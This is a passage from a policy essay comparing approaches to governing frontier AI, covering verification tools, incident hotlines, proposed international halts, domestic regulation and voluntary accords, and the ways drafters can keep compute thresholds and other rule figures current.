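The reason to develop verification before negotiating is that a government can hardly accept a limit it cannot check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that good verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. If Harack and colleagues are right that the tools take five years to develop, a government that waits for a crisis will not have them in time. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated US government project, including a defence contract with Nvidia to speed up work on monitoring features in chips. Fist and colleagues include verification among their "low-regret" policies, which should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear.

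People who hold this view should be willing to negotiate sooner if a full-scale trial reaches the required detection rate with existing equipment. They should lose confidence in the view if trained teams can still get staged violations past the tools after several years of work.

Others would begin with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps between rivals such as notification channels. War on the Rocks (2026) cites a Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline led to permanent nuclear risk reduction centres in 1987, which took on cyber crises in 2013. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the US election. This modest channel gained new uses over half a century without either country first agreeing to limit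 its weapons.

The weakness is that a state can stop taking part whenever it likes. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. The US–China AI talks held in Geneva in 2024 also lapsed when the US administration changed. The Asia Society briefing attributes the lapse mainly to the talks being staffed by generalists, without institutions that had technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

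The first serious incident will be good evidence of whether this approach works. If the government whose company caused the incident sends a useful warning before the victim finds out, the channel should be given more responsibilities. If its warnings regularly arrive after press reports, the two countries need binding duties.

MIRI wants an international halt first, enforced with intrusive inspections until better verification tools are ready. Its Technical Governance Team believes there is a significant chance that developers will build smarter-than-human AI before 2030, but five years of verification research starting now would end in late 2031. The team has also studied how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. Anyone who accepts those premises should prefer a crude agreement now to a precise one that comes too late.

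*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, acknowledges that many of its proposed thresholds are guesses and that some states may prefer smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something in between, with audits above a compute threshold and a network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Koonin (2026) argues against international limits in general, citing problems with verification, national self-interest and the benefits people would lose.

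The case for a halt would weaken if progress slowed markedly for several years, or if researchers found reliable ways to control models more capable than their testers. It would become much stronger if AI systems began doing most of the work of building their successors and people could no longer check it.

A fourth approach starts with domestic oversight and coordinates it internationally later. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests national risk assessments, pre-approvals and reports on data centre use, which an international agency could later harmonise and monitor. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), turns to constraints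 that governments can verify, report and audit.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that already recur in American and foreign legislation on frontier models, including a safety framework that the developer must keep up to date. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from handling model evaluations, incident monitoring and oversight of companies that provide computing power internationally. Those would be sensible places to start joining national systems together.

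Two countries' laws can look alike and still be incompatible, however. Their regulators could test for this by separately classifying the same ten models and five incidents, then trying to use each other's files. If they still disagree after revising their rules, they should negotiate common standards before either country builds much more.

The US administration would avoid any binding international rules. The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows enough to write a rule that will last, and a mistake in a treaty is harder to correct than one in a company policy. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a similar case in domestic policy for the White House Accord. Companies can adapt voluntary commitments as models change and choose auditors without a licensing system, and the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks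 its public promises. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord contains no detailed standards for what auditors must test.

The Accord's deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 will provide some evidence about whether the voluntary approach works. It will look much better if the companies meet them, publish unfavourable findings and have fewer serious incidents, and worse if a company misses a deadline and faces no consequences. A cross-border accident caused by a company that had made no promises would be stronger evidence for binding rules between states.

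Governments can pursue more than one of the first four approaches at once. Engineers can test network taps while legislators write a testing duty and diplomats run an incident channel. The sharp conflict is between a binding halt and a refusal of binding rules.

### Keeping the rule current

Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules tied to characteristics of models, such as training compute, may quickly go out of date. Drafters have five main ways to deal with this, and each makes the law less predictable or gives the industry a new opportunity to apply pressure. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry gains enough influence to steer its regulator.

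| Method | Cost in legal certainty | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Technical annex that the parties can change separately from the main text | Companies cannot rely on today's figures for a long project | Industry specialists may write the details while few outsiders are watching |
| Delegated power for a regulator to change figures or issue guidance | A court may decide that the regulator went too far | Lobbyists can concentrate on one office |
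| Expert panel that recommends changes | Small if it only advises, larger if its findings bind | High if its members need the companies' data, money or computing power |
| Fixed review date | Uncertainty grows as the date approaches | Companies can prepare for the review years ahead, while public interest fades |
| Expiry clause that ends a rule unless legislators renew it | The whole duty may disappear | Opponents need only delay the renewal |

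Aviation relies heavily on annexes. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* credits aviation's rulebook with adapting from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a country that cannot follow one must tell the others how its practice differs. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for test procedures, but it would work badly for the compute threshold, because a country could exempt its own developers by declaring a higher threshold.

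The EU's incident rules show a benefit and a risk of delegated guidance. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on AI systems, not the models inside them, so an attack on a model that caused no physical damage might not have to be reported. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Issuing guidelines was much quicker than amending the Act, but a provider could ask a court whether guidelines can add something the definition leaves out.

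Secrecy makes a changing rule even harder to follow. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asked a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system in which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) prefers the method used in export controls, where governments have published thresholds such as processor performance but kept their assessment methods classified. The regulator for the example rule should likewise publish the reference score and keep the test tasks secret.

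Expert panels need both expertise and independence from the companies. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told the Broadband Breakfast panel that only people with access to AI chips can do the research needed to hold laboratories accountable. Auditors also need independence. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR describes "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's advisers suggest licences that the state can revoke, and ask the state to consider assigning auditors itself.

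Rasser adds that refusing to build an agency does not prevent capture. He thinks the June shutdown shows how unvalidated private claims can determine public decisions when no institution exists to check them. His proposed agency would have its own resources and safeguards against industry influence.

Rules can be reviewed after particular events as well as on fixed dates. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's recommendations would have the Office of Emergency Services investigate after every emergency shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Event-based reviews catch problems sooner, but none take place in a year without such an event, so a rule also needs a fixed review date.

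Under an expiry clause, legislators must reconsider a rule or lose it. In July 2023 the US Congress let the law behind a security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire, and the government lost its power to inspect plants under that programme. For AI, drafters should let a rule's figures expire but keep the duty it imposes. The example rule could say: *The regulator must confirm or change every figure in the annex each year, publish its reasons and give 90 days' notice. If it misses the date, the expert panel's latest published recommendation takes effect.* The regulator then couldn't keep the old figures just by doing nothing. This default also gives the panel power, so its members should disclose their funding, and the regulator should pay for their computing.

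### Signs that an input is missing

Many gaps are visible before anything goes wrong:

- Legislators leave a central term undefined. California's proposed cap covers the computing power that companies devote to having AI do AI research. As Wiblin notes, the law will need a definition of that research that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work.
- A threshold stays the same while the technology changes, as the EU's has since 2023. The regulator may lack measurements, staff or a deadline.
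- A duty exists but nobody can test compliance. Regroup Playbook reports that AI auditors want a globally recognised benchmark, which does not yet exist.
- Engineers have a working tool that no law requires anyone to use. Network taps and re-running are heading for this position unless a regulator or a treaty creates a demand for them.
- The people who can test a model have no power to act on the result, like the staff of CAISI.
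- Officials use a power without being able to tell a company what would satisfy them, as in June 2026.

Some of these signs can mislead. Legislators sometimes leave a term vague because they could not have passed the law otherwise, and an old threshold may still be the right one. A drafter can check a term by asking two engineers to apply it separately to the same few models. If their answers differ, researchers have more work to do on the definition. A similar check for a tool is to ask which official would have to act on a failed result, and under which law. If nobody can answer, the legislature is holding up the work and more engineering won't help.
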